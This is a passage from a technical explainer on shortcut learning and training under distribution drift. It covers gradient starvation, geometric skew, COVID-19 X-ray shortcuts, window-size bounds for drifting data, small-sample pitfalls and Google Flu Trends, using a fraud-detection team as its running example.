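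*Gradient Starvation* turns the idea into a theorem. It defines a feature's strength from the training data and the network's starting state. The network's response to a feature is how much its final scores depend on that feature. One feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the final response to the second. The theorem is that this happens whenever two features differ in strength and tend to occur in the same examples. The proof requires two classes, two weakly linked features, weight decay (a common penalty on large weights), and a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights during training.

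Real networks don't meet all these conditions, so the experiments matter more. In one, a network had to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When a straight line could not quite separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network learned to use only one coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, other regularisation methods and a different optimiser did not restore the curve.

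A further experiment on the coloured digits replaced weight decay with a penalty on large output scores. This keeps margins small, so that training pictures continue to change the weights after the network has learned colour. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network had still learned colour, as shown by its error rate of about 90% on coloured pictures with no digit, which matched the ERM network's. But it was less confident in colour and had learned shape as well. The result is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for the penalty as a remedy, because the settings were tuned on the test environment, which a real team would not have.

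### Geometric skew

Neither explanation covers the case in which the lasting feature is simple and always right while the shortcut is sometimes wrong. In Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, linear classifiers still rely on the shortcut in such cases. The standard illustration is telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Nagarajan and colleagues made the task as easy as they could:

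- The animal's shape always determines the label, and the distribution of shapes never changes.
- Given the label, the background is independent of the shape.
- The background has only two values in training, and the classifier receives it as a separate input.

A linear classifier trained by gradient descent on separable data gradually approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weight norm (overall length) that still gives every training case a margin of at least 1. If shape were a single number, −1 for every camel and 1 for every cow, this classifier would ignore the background. Why, then, do classifiers trained on real pictures use it?

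Real animals vary in shape, and Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a classifier needs larger weights to separate more of the animals by shape. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more unusual and difficult cases, but they take the pattern as given. A classifier that uses only shape therefore needs a large norm to give every animal a margin of 1. If it also puts some weight on the background, the background supplies most of the margin for the majority of animals, which stand where their species usually does. The shape weights then mainly have to separate the minority, camels on grass and cows on sand. Because there are few of these, much smaller shape weights are enough, even though they also have to outweigh the misleading background. The max-margin classifier has the smallest norm, so it uses the background.

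Let r be the norm needed to classify the minority by shape, divided by the norm needed to classify all the animals by shape. The weight w on the background, whose values are −1 and 1, then satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If the minority is nearly as hard to classify as the whole set, r is close to 1 and w has to be close to 0. But if r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Moving a cow from grass to sand then lowers its margin by at least 1.2, so a cow that had a margin of 1 is misclassified. The lower bound on w guarantees such mistakes whenever r is less than 1/16.

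Training also stops after a finite time, which can leave a classifier dependent on the background even when the max-margin classifier would ignore it. At the start, all training examples affect the weights about equally, so the background weight grows at a rate proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the share of animals on their usual background. For p = 0.9, this factor is 0.8. Later steps can undo this growth, but the examples affect the weights less as their margins grow. The background's influence relative to shape therefore falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this effect in neural networks by copying the majority pictures until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. The copies left the geometry of the data unchanged, but the networks became more dependent on the shortcut.

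The theorems apply to linear classifiers. For larger networks the geometric argument is an informal explanation, though Nagarajan and colleagues found failures that fit it. In one test, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a minority had a greenish one, but the tint was unrelated to the animal. Accuracy still fell by at least 20 points when every test photograph had the greenish tint. They conclude that even on very easy tasks, classifiers come to depend on shortcuts in more than one way. A remedy for one mechanism may therefore leave the others in place.

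### Chest X-rays and the source of the data

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined neural networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, several groups had reported that such networks were highly accurate. Many of these groups had trained them on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease in the training data.

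DeGrave and colleagues built a dataset of the same kind. The 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of images from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. They trained a standard image network on part of this dataset and tested it on the rest, where it did very well. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, it lost half of its predictive performance. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays also did well on Spanish X-rays held out for testing and poorly on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region and were published by the same research team.

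DeGrave and colleagues also tested whether concept shift had caused the loss. The published images probably showed visible signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The loss remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Simpler models did no better, so the size of the network did not explain the loss either.

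DeGrave and colleagues also looked for the cues that the network used. The most influential pixels were sometimes in the lungs, but often at the image edges or in the markers that radiographers place to show left and right, which differed in style between the data sources. When the researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the positive X-ray's marker and fell for the other. These changes were larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the odds, because the patients' position differed between the data sources.

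A test at another hospital can miss some shortcuts. The difference in patient position occurred in both datasets, so it could have helped the network on the Spanish X-rays too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude, partly by inference, that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the performance. They showed that networks can also detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, which makes these possible shortcuts but doesn't prove that the COVID-19 detector used them.

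Domain-adversarial training would not have helped here. If all the positive images come from one source, features that look the same for both sources can't contain information about the disease. Better data collection is more promising. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search for particular shortcuts in four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. Differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in the collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain shortcuts that the search did not cover.

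### Equal scores, different models

In the structural cases above, the shortcut improves the test score. D'Amour and colleagues argue that many failures have another cause, which they call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many models with equally good held-out scores. Suppose shape and colour both agree with the label on every training and held-out picture. A rule based on shape, a rule based on colour and many mixtures of the two then all score 100%. If the relationship between colour and label later reverses, the shape rule stays at 100% and the colour rule drops to 0%. Both rules had the same held-out score, so incidental details of the training procedure determine which one a team gets.

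One such detail is the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model on the same data several times, changing only details of this kind, and confirmed that the held-out scores were practically equal. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that an ordinary held-out test does not cover. Some compare accuracy across subgroups, some use data from a shifted distribution, and others change one aspect of an input to see whether the output changes. (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, use a check of the last type, counting how often a network's answer changes when the same digit appears in another colour.)

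D'Amour and colleagues found that the copies of a model differed from one another on the stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. This suggests that the shortcut is not necessary for a good score, because if it were, every copy should fail in much the same way. For a fraud team, it means that two models that each find 48 frauds per 100 alerts may not be equally safe to use next month, even if the same code produced both.

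This seems to conflict with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks repeatedly learned the same feature, probably because they had made one feature much simpler than the others. When several features are about equally easy to learn, chance has more influence on which one a network learns. If the copies vary, a team can keep the one that does best on a relevant stress test, often without losing ordinary accuracy. If all the copies fail in the same way, the team has to change the data or the training method.

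### Vision-language models

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, learn from far more varied data than the networks described so far. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models still use shortcuts. An umbrella in a visibly sunny picture, for example, can lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy.

Yang and colleagues started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers narrowed these to 194 errors that a misleading feature seemed to explain. For each error, Yang and colleagues generated ten pictures with the feature and ten without it, and they kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

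All fifteen models tested scored between 15.3% and 37.9% on the 124 original questions, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. The low scores are partly due to the test including only questions that had already misled GPT-4o, which came joint last. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test. GPT-4o scored 47% on those with the misleading feature, and the best model, o4-mini, scored 51%, against 82% on ordinary questions. The models all date from spring 2025 or earlier, so these figures show that broad training data had not removed the problem by then, but they don't describe the best systems of late 2026.

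Adding a warning about misleading features to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions from 16% to 42%. Yang and colleagues also further trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on generated pictures with misleading features. Its accuracy on types of shortcut absent from this training rose from 42% to 80%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73% to 57%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models' normal performance depends partly on shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that the model learned to avoid obvious answers even when they were right, because the obvious answer was wrong in every training picture.

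### When an unstable feature is worth using

If shortcuts contribute to normal performance, removing them lowers it. *Gradient Starvation* gives an example in which a network had to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. With ERM, the network was right 94.6% of the time on average but only 40.4% of the time for blond men, who made up less than 1% of the training pictures. A version of the penalty on large scores raised this worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%. Whether that is an improvement overall depends on how serious the mistakes are and whether the rare group will become more common.

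Starvation can be useful while the dominant feature still predicts the label, because a network that never learns the weaker features has fewer opportunities to fit noise. *Gradient Starvation* therefore describes the problem as what the network fails to learn, and compares it to studying a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Following the arrows isn't a mistake, but a student who learns nothing else can't play a new game without them.

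For a model that has to choose one cue, the colour example gives a rough threshold. If there is a probability q that colour will have reversed when the model is used, the colour rule's expected accuracy is

0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q,

which is better than the 75% from shape as long as q is below about 19%. The same calculation applies to a model that its owners keep retraining. Suppose that colour reverses every ten weeks, and that a retrained model learns the new relation and scores 90% again. If retraining takes one week, the colour rule averages 82%. If it takes two weeks, the average is 74%, and the team would do better with shape. A fraud team may therefore be right to use a gang's taste for headphones, provided that it can collect enough new labels to notice and correct for the gang's next choice in time.

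## How the speed of change limits the usable data

A team that keeps retraining its model has to choose a training window, which is the span of most recent data the model learns from. A short window gives the model few examples, while a long one includes many examples from before the latest changes. The best length depends on how fast the environment changes, and even at that length some extra error remains.

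### Statistical error and drift error

Suppose a fraud team fits its model by ERM to its last r labelled cases. A candidate rule's error rate on those cases can differ from its error rate on today's payments for two reasons. One is chance, which produces a gap of order √(ν/r) for all candidate rules at once, where ν is their VC dimension, the measure of flexibility used earlier. For linear rules over nine features, ν is 10.

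The other reason is drift. Let Δ be the drift rate, the most that any candidate rule's true error rate can change from one labelled case to the next. A rule's true error rate k cases ago may then differ from today's by up to kΔ. The cases in a window of the last r cases have an average age of about r/2, so a rule's true error rate, averaged over the window, differs from today's by at most about rΔ/2.

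ERM picks the rule that does best on the window. On today's payments, that rule can be worse than the best candidate by at most twice the sum of the two gaps. With all constants set to one for simplicity,

excess error ≤ √(ν/r) + rΔ.

Statistical error falls as the window grows, while drift error rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window and the bound at that window:

r = (ν / 4Δ²)^(1/3), excess error ≤ 3(νΔ/4)^(1/3) ≈ 1.9(νΔ)^(1/3).

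So the best window scales as (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), and the error scales as the cube root of νΔ. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012) derived the same result in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, with explicit constants that depend on the loss function and the confidence level.

For ν = 10, the formula gives these values at two drift rates:

| Window (cases) | Statistical error | Total if Δ = 0.0001 | Total if Δ = 0.0008 |
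|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 157 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 630 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 2,500 | 0.06 | 0.31 | over 1 |

At the lower rate, the best window is about 630 cases, and the bound on extra error is 0.19, or 19 percentage points. At the higher rate, the best window is about 157 cases, and the bound is 0.38. Keeping the window at 630 cases when the drift sped up would raise the bound to 0.63. The constants of a real problem would change these figures, but not how they scale.

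### Fewer labels have the same effect as faster change

Δ equals the drift per day divided by the number of labels per day. At the fraud team's 100 labels a day, Δ = 0.0001 means that a rule's error rate can change by one percentage point a day. Δ would rise to 0.0008, and the bound would double, if fraudsters changed their methods eight times as fast or if the team's budget fell to 12.5 labels a day.

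The length of the best window in days does change, though. It is about 6 days at first, shrinks to a day and a half when fraudsters change their methods faster, and grows to almost two weeks when there are fewer labels. A company with few labels therefore has to train on older data and still ends up with fewer cases.

More labels help less than they would in a stable environment. The competitor with 70,000 labels a week has a hundred times as many, but this only lowers the bound from 0.19 to 0.04, a factor of less than five. In a stable environment, it would cut the statistical error by a factor of ten.

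Late labels add an error that no choice of window can remove. If every label arrives ten days after the payment, the newest case in the window is 1,000 cases old. At the lower drift rate, this adds 1,000Δ, or 0.1, to the bound.

Faster change also favours simpler models. Raising ν from 10 to 80 doubles the bound, from 0.19 to 0.38 when Δ is 0.0001. By this measure, the more flexible model is worth using only if its best rule is at least 19 percentage points more accurate than the simpler model's. If the drift were a thousand times slower, an advantage of about 2 points would be enough.

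### The proofs behind the cube root

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, studied an easier problem. Their learner repeatedly answers a question and then sees the right answer. The inputs always come from the same distribution, and at any moment some candidate rule is right about every case. Only the correct rule changes, by at most Δ per observation.

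When the labels have no noise, bad rules can be identified quickly because every mistake counts against them. The statistical error is then of order ν/r instead of √(ν/r), ignoring logarithms. Minimising ν/r + rΔ gives a window of √(ν/Δ) and an error of 2√(νΔ). With ν = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the window is 316 cases and the error is 0.06. Helmbold and Long proved that the simple method of picking the rule with the fewest mistakes on recent examples achieves this square-root law up to a logarithmic factor. They also proved that no method can do better for linear classifiers or axis-aligned boxes, however much computing power it has.

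Fraud labels don't fit this model, because two payments with identical inputs can have different outcomes. *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) allowed the whole joint distribution of inputs and outcomes to drift and gave an upper limit on the drift rate below which learning is possible. It takes many more cases to tell a rule with a 20% error rate from one with 25% than to rule out a bad rule when a perfect one exists. The statistical error therefore falls only as 1/√r, and the square root becomes a cube root.

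Barve and Long nearly settled the rate in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (1996). They showed that a learner can stay within ε of the best rule's error if the drift per observation, Δ, is at most of order ε³/(ν log(1/ε)), and that no learner can do so in general if Δ is above order ε³/ν. Solving Δ = ε³/ν for ε gives an excess error of order (νΔ)^(1/3). Long proved an upper bound on this error without the logarithm in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (1999), so the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant.

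These results use the L1 distance or the closely related total variation distance to measure drift. Mohri and Muñoz Medina replaced them with the discrepancy, which is the largest difference between any candidate rule's average losses under two distributions. This is the measure used to define Δ above. When losses lie between 0 and 1, the discrepancy is never larger than the L1 distance and can be much smaller.

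The cube root also appears in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026), which gives an efficient algorithm for learning linear classifiers. When every label has the same chance of being wrong, the algorithm's excess error is of order Δ^(1/3)/γ, ignoring logarithmic factors, where γ is the margin between the classes.

### Why older data cannot fill the gap

A company with few recent labels usually has many old ones. In a stable environment every additional case would help, but under steady drift, as the window extends further back, each added case reduces the statistical error by less and adds more drift error. In the table, extending the window from 630 to 2,500 cases at the lower drift rate halves the statistical error but raises the total error from 0.19 to 0.31.

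Giving old cases less weight instead of discarding them makes little difference. If the weights fall by a constant percentage with each step into the past, as in exponential smoothing, and the effective sample size is 630, the weighted average age of the cases is about 315, the same as for an ordinary window of 630 cases. Weights that fall in a straight line to zero give the lowest average age for a given effective sample size, but here that is still about 280.

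The lower bound applies to every possible method. Intuitively, a learner with r cases can't reliably detect a change smaller than about √(ν/r), while the distribution can move by rΔ over those cases. These two amounts are equal when r is (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), so the environment can change by about the cube root of νΔ before any learner has enough data to detect it.

A method can do better if it has more information about the change. For example, if the drift always goes in the same direction, old data show where the distribution is heading. Freund and Mansour proved better bounds for such cases in 1997. But fraudsters who react to a bank's defences may not keep changing their behaviour in the same direction.

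### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The formula for the best window requires the drift Δ, which a company rarely knows. A company that overestimates the drift discards useful data, and one that underestimates it trains on misleading data. Measuring the drift directly is often impossible, because each distribution may produce only one observation before it changes.

*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) gives a partial solution, which works when labels contain no noise. If every rule makes many mistakes on a window of data, the target must have drifted within that window, so the learner can use the mistakes to decide how long the window can be. When labels are noisy, mistakes can come from the noise, so they don't prove that anything has changed.

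Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) solved the problem for noisy labels in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*. Their algorithm starts with the most recent case and keeps doubling the window. At each step, it finds the largest difference, over all candidate rules, between a rule's average loss on the last r cases and its average loss on the last 2r. Suppose a rule that approves small gift-card purchases has an error rate of 10% on the older half of the 2r cases and 30% on the newer half. Its average error is 30% on the last r cases and 20% on the last 2r, a difference of 10 percentage points.

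S(r) is an upper limit on the statistical error with r cases. If the largest difference is at most 4S(r), the algorithm doubles the window and repeats the comparison. Otherwise, it stops and returns r. It also stops when too few cases are left to double the window again.

With this comparison, the algorithm doesn't need to know how far either window is from today's distribution. Doubling the window reduces the main part of the statistical error by a known proportion, about 29%. It can increase the drift error by at most the distance between the two windows' distributions, which the algorithm can estimate from the data. While that distance is small, the longer window's error bound is at least as good as the shorter one's. If the distance is large, at least one of the last 2r cases came from a distribution that differs from today's by more than S(r), so longer windows may include substantial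 drift.

Checking every candidate rule separately would be impossible for most models, but Mazzetto and Upfal showed that for classification a single training run is enough. The team flips the labels of the newer half, so that frauds count as genuine and genuine payments as frauds, and fits a rule to all 2r cases. A rule that fits this altered data well is accurate on the older half and inaccurate on the newer half, so the two halves differ. The method assumes that the opposite of each candidate rule is also a candidate. Finding the exact best rule is computationally hard for many models, but an approximation also works, with a weaker guarantee.

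With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting model's excess error is at most a constant times the smallest value, over all windows r, of

√(ν/r) + D(r) + √( log(log(r+1)/δ) / r ),

where D(r) is the largest distance between today's distribution and any other in the window. The price of not knowing the drift is the log(r+1) inside the other logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. Mazzetto and Upfal also proved a matching lower bound. For any method and any limits on how D(r) grows, some sequence of distributions within those limits causes an error of the same order with probability at least 1/8.

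The guarantee can be much better than the cube-root law, because D(r) measures how far past distributions are from today's and doesn't add up the steps in between. Suppose two rare types of payment alternate between safe and fraudulent, so the distribution changes by Δ at every step but never moves further than Δ from today's. A team that assumed the steps added up would use only 630 cases and get a bound of 0.19. With 100,000 past labels, the adaptive algorithm can use nearly all of them, and √(ν/r) falls to about 0.01. The algorithm can also use nearly all of its data when there is no drift.

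### When the constants matter

The constant in this guarantee is large enough to cause problems when there are few labels. The last r cases make up half of the last 2r, so the two averages can never differ by more than one half. With ν = 10 and the constants in S(r) set to one, the stopping threshold 4S(r) stays above one half until r exceeds 640. Since the window takes the values 1, 2, 4 and so on, the algorithm can't detect drift until the window reaches 1,024 cases, however large the change. The best window at the higher drift rate was only 157 cases. The proof also multiplies the statistical error by 21, so its bound exceeds 100% for any window shorter than about 4,400 cases.

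A team could lower the threshold, but the proof would no longer apply. Comparing windows is a reasonable method for a company with a few hundred labels a week and fast drift, but the company has to test the method's value on its own data.

The estimate of the statistical error determines when the algorithm stops, so a more accurate estimate would help. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) presents a method that estimates this error from the data for a simpler task, tracking how often each possible value occurs. For example, an online retailer might sell 10,000 products, of which 100 account for nearly all purchases. The 2023 method needs to know the number of products in advance and uses an error bound of order √(10,000/r). The newer method can achieve a statistical error closer to √(100/r), a tenth as large, and it also works when the range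 of products changes.

*An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to data with no true labels. Several imperfect labelling rules vote on each case, and the method chooses its window of recent data based on changes in how often the rules agree. In tests on synthetic data, images and video, it stayed accurate as the drift changed, while fixed windows were not consistently accurate. This is evidence that adaptive windows can work in practice, although the study concerns estimating how accurate the labelling rules are, not training a classifier on scarce labels.

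In *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025) estimate the current value of a drifting average without choosing a window. Their simplest version starts from the average of the whole history and adds corrections, each based on the difference between the newer and older halves of a block of data. It drops corrections small enough to be noise and shrinks the others. This achieves nearly the same guarantee as the 2023 algorithm, and for classification it needs only one training run, instead of a number that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. More elaborate versions can follow a smooth trend, for which the longest stable window may be very short. These versions gave more accurate estimates in numerical tests, but Baby and colleagues did not construct a case in which the theory guarantees a faster rate.

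### Changes the bounds describe badly

The cube-root law describes the worst case, in which every change makes old data more misleading, but some changes don't have this effect. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) gives the example of a linear regression in which only the amount of noise changes. Suppose a company predicts its weekly fraud losses, and the losses become more erratic while their expected value for given inputs stays the same. Every prediction rule's expected squared error rises by the same amount, so the best rule doesn't change. The company can train on its whole history, and its excess error is of order p/n for p features and n past cases, the same as it would be if the noise had stayed constant.

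The discrepancy between old and new data still rises, because it measures the increase in each rule's loss. Algorithms that use it to choose a window, such as Mazzetto and Upfal's, may therefore discard data that are still useful. Brock and Nagler measure how far the best rule has moved. In linear regression, the excess squared error is proportional to the square of that movement. If the best coefficients move by Δ per observation, the best window length r minimises p/r + (rΔ)². It is still proportional to (p/Δ²)^(1/3), but the error is now proportional to (pΔ)^(2/3), which is much smaller when drift is slow. An eightfold rise in the speed of drift then quadruples the error instead of doubling it.

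Most of these results also assume independent observations. If 700 related cases carry only as much information as 200 independent ones, ν in the formula is effectively 3.5 times larger, and the bound rises by about half, from 0.19 to 0.29. Hanneke and Yang relaxed the assumption in 2019 for observations whose dependence fades with time. *Online Learning for Autoregressive Multilayer Stochastic Block Models under Stationarity and Non-Stationarity* (2026) analyses an adaptive window for changing networks, where observations also depend on earlier ones. The window shrinks after substantial drift or an abrupt change and grows while the network is stable.

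Sudden breaks need a different calculation, because no single value of Δ describes them well. If the distribution moves by 0.1 overnight and is otherwise stable, a Δ large enough to cover the break would give a window of six cases, even in years when nothing changes. It is more useful to compare the size of the break with the statistical error on the data collected since. With ν = 10, that error falls to 0.1 only after 1,000 cases, or ten days at 100 labels a day. Until then, a model fitted to plentiful data from before the break may be the better choice, even though those data are out of date. Bartlett, Ben-David and Kulkarni studied infrequent but arbitrary changes of this kind in *Learning changing concepts by exploiting the structure of change*. Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee also covers them, because it depends only on which distributions fall inside the window.

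Recurring drift is harder for window-based methods, because a window can't include an earlier period without also including the months between then and now. Suppose a company has 700 labels from this December and 3,000 from last December, when shoppers and fraudsters behaved the same way. Using both sets would reduce the statistical error from 0.12 to 0.05, but a continuous window that reached last December would also include the spring and summer. Mohri and Muñoz Medina's method can weight each period separately, based on how much it differs from the present. Estimating those differences requires many labelled cases from each period, including the current one, so the method is least reliable just after an old pattern returns.

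## What a small sample hides

When the environment changes fast, a team has few usable cases, because a short training window excludes most of the old ones. A model fitted to few cases can be fragile even before anything drifts. Unrelated features may correlate with the outcome by chance, and the sample may lack the cases that would expose a shortcut. Data from a single period or site also can't show which relationships differ in other periods or sites.

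### Chance correlations

Suppose investigators have confirmed ten frauds of a new type and compare them with ten genuine payments. The company records 1,000 yes-or-no features for each payment, such as whether the buyer used a voucher. Assume that none of the features has anything to do with the fraud, and that each is a separate coin toss. The probability that a given feature matches the label in at least 15 of the 20 cases is

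[C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021.

About 21 of the 1,000 features will therefore match the label at least 75% of the time, and the best will most likely match it in 17 of the 20 cases, or 85%. A model that relies on that feature will be right half the time on new payments. Its owners may mistake this for sudden drift, although nothing has changed.

With 200 balanced cases, a useless feature has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching the label at least 75% of the time, and the best of 1,000 useless features will match it only about 61% of the time. A feature that really does predict fraud 75% of the time would therefore stand out, whereas with 20 cases it would be lost among the about 21 useless features that do at least as well by chance.

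A stricter standard removes chance correlations, but it also removes some real ones. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, gives the example of 10,000 candidate variables and 100 observations. If a forecaster keeps only variables that pass a significance test at the 0.0001 level, one irrelevant variable remains on average, but relevant variables with weaker effects fail the test too. In the fraud example, a threshold of 18 matches out of 20 would let through 0.2 useless features on average, but the real one would pass only 9% of the time.

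### Missing counterexamples

Unlike a chance correlation, a shortcut predicts the outcome in the population the training data came from. If it holds 95% of the time, a sample of 100 cases will contain about five exceptions, and only those exceptions can distinguish it from a relation that always holds. A sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none.

A small test set has the same weakness. A hundred held-out cases also contain about five exceptions, so a model that gets every exception wrong can still score 95%. If a model gets four of the five right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on exceptions is 28% to 99%.

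A flexible model can also memorise the five exceptions by incidental details, such as the exact amount and time of each payment, and follow the shortcut everywhere else. Its training error is then zero, but it will probably be wrong about the next exception.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied how this depends on the size of the model. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. The other, Waterbirds, was to tell waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Sagawa and colleagues weighted the training loss so that each combination of label and shortcut counted equally, however few examples it had. They then compared small models with models large enough to fit every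 training picture:

| Task and model | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error in testing |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, best small model | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, large models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so a team that looked only at the average would have chosen the models that did worst on the rare groups.

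Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by how much each solution has to memorise. If 300 of 3,000 training cases are exceptions to the shortcut, and noise makes the lasting feature misleading in 600, a model has to memorise 300 cases to use the shortcut and 600 to use the lasting feature. In a simplified linear setting, they proved that the squared weight norm needed for the shortcut solution grows with the number of exceptions, but without the shortcut it grows with the total number of cases. Training favours the smallest norm, as with the cows and camels, so the model uses the shortcut when exceptions are rare and the lasting feature is noisy. Weighting the groups doesn't help, because the smallest-norm solution is the same with or without the weights.

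Their simulations fit this account. Larger models did worse on the rare groups when the shortcut held for 90% of cases, but better when it held for only half. Removing cases to balance the groups also helped. Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of the CelebA training pictures, with equal numbers from each group. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, and its average error was almost the same as that of the smallest network trained on all the pictures. But this works only if the remaining sample is large enough. Balancing 100 cases with five exceptions would leave a company with ten, few enough for chance correlations to mislead the model again.

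Larger models are not always worse for rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM without group weights did badly on those groups at every size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested ERM on more datasets, with image and language networks of various widths and depths. Extra size never reduced worst-group accuracy in their tests. It raised it for pretrained networks on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a language task, but made little difference on CelebA or for networks trained from scratch. *AGRO* (2022) also reports that larger and better pretrained models improved both average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, but the gap between the two stayed the same. A team that doesn't know its rare groups therefore has good reason to prefer a large pretrained model, though size alone may not solve the problem.

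More recent studies support the role of memorisation. *FairDropout* (2025) shows a large gap between training and test accuracy on CelebA's rare groups. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorised cases to a small share of a network's neurons. Altering these neurons substantially lowered accuracy on rare groups but had little effect on common ones.

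### Data from one period or site

Extra cases from the same source can reveal exceptions that occur there, but they can't show which relations fail elsewhere. For finding those failures, the number of separate environments matters more than the number of cases. Suppose a relation reverses at 20% of hospitals. A researcher with data from one randomly chosen hospital has an 80% chance of seeing only the usual relation, whether the hospital supplies a hundred X-rays or a million. With three randomly chosen hospitals, the chance is still 51%, and it takes 14 to bring it below 5%.

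Even this is optimistic if the hospitals share equipment or procedures, since a relation may hold at all 14 only because of what they share. Time periods pose the same problem. Three years of weekly data contain 156 observations but only three winters, and if flu peaks in all of them, the data aren't enough to separate signs of flu from signs of winter. Training methods that search for invariant relations also need several environments, and the number depends on the method.

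### Bias, variance and a moving target

Statisticians usually describe the effect of sample size by dividing a model's expected squared error into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise.

If we fit the same kind of model to many samples of the same size, bias is the difference between the models' average prediction and the true mean, and variance is how much their predictions differ from one another. Noise is the variation that no model can predict. Extra parameters tend to reduce bias, because the model can represent more relations, but also tend to raise variance, because it can fit more chance patterns in the sample. A simple rule with some bias can therefore predict better than a complex model when there is little data.

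Change gives some simple rules a further advantage. Castle's commentary compares a model fitted to years of data with a rule that predicts the next value will equal the last. If a weekly figure varies independently around a fixed mean with variance σ², a forecaster who has learned the mean from a long history has an expected squared error of σ². The last-value rule has an expected squared error of 2σ², because it adds the noise in last week's figure to the noise in this week's.

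If the mean then jumps by 3σ without warning, both forecasts miss the jump in the first week, and the error rises to 10σ² for the old mean and 11σ² for the last-value rule. From the second week on, the last-value rule's error returns to 2σ², while the old mean's error stays at 10σ² until someone updates it. Any jump larger than σ makes the last-value rule better from the second week. In this example, the old model failed because the jump made it biased. It had almost no variance, so overfitting was not the cause.

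### Google Flu Trends and last week's figure

Google Flu Trends (GFT) was a service that used search queries to estimate the share of US doctor visits related to flu. Its target was the weekly figure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history. The developers selected 45 variables from 50 million queries and combined them in a linear model trained on data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on data from 2007 to 2008, its estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

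Correlation can hide a constant error, since predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15. But the larger problem was the limited range of conditions in the data. GFT was trained on years in which flu was common in winter and rare in summer, and it underestimated the swine flu of summer 2009. While selecting search terms, the developers had noticed that searches about high school basketball rose and fell with flu cases, because both follow the winter season. They removed those terms by hand, but other seasonal terms were harder to recognise.

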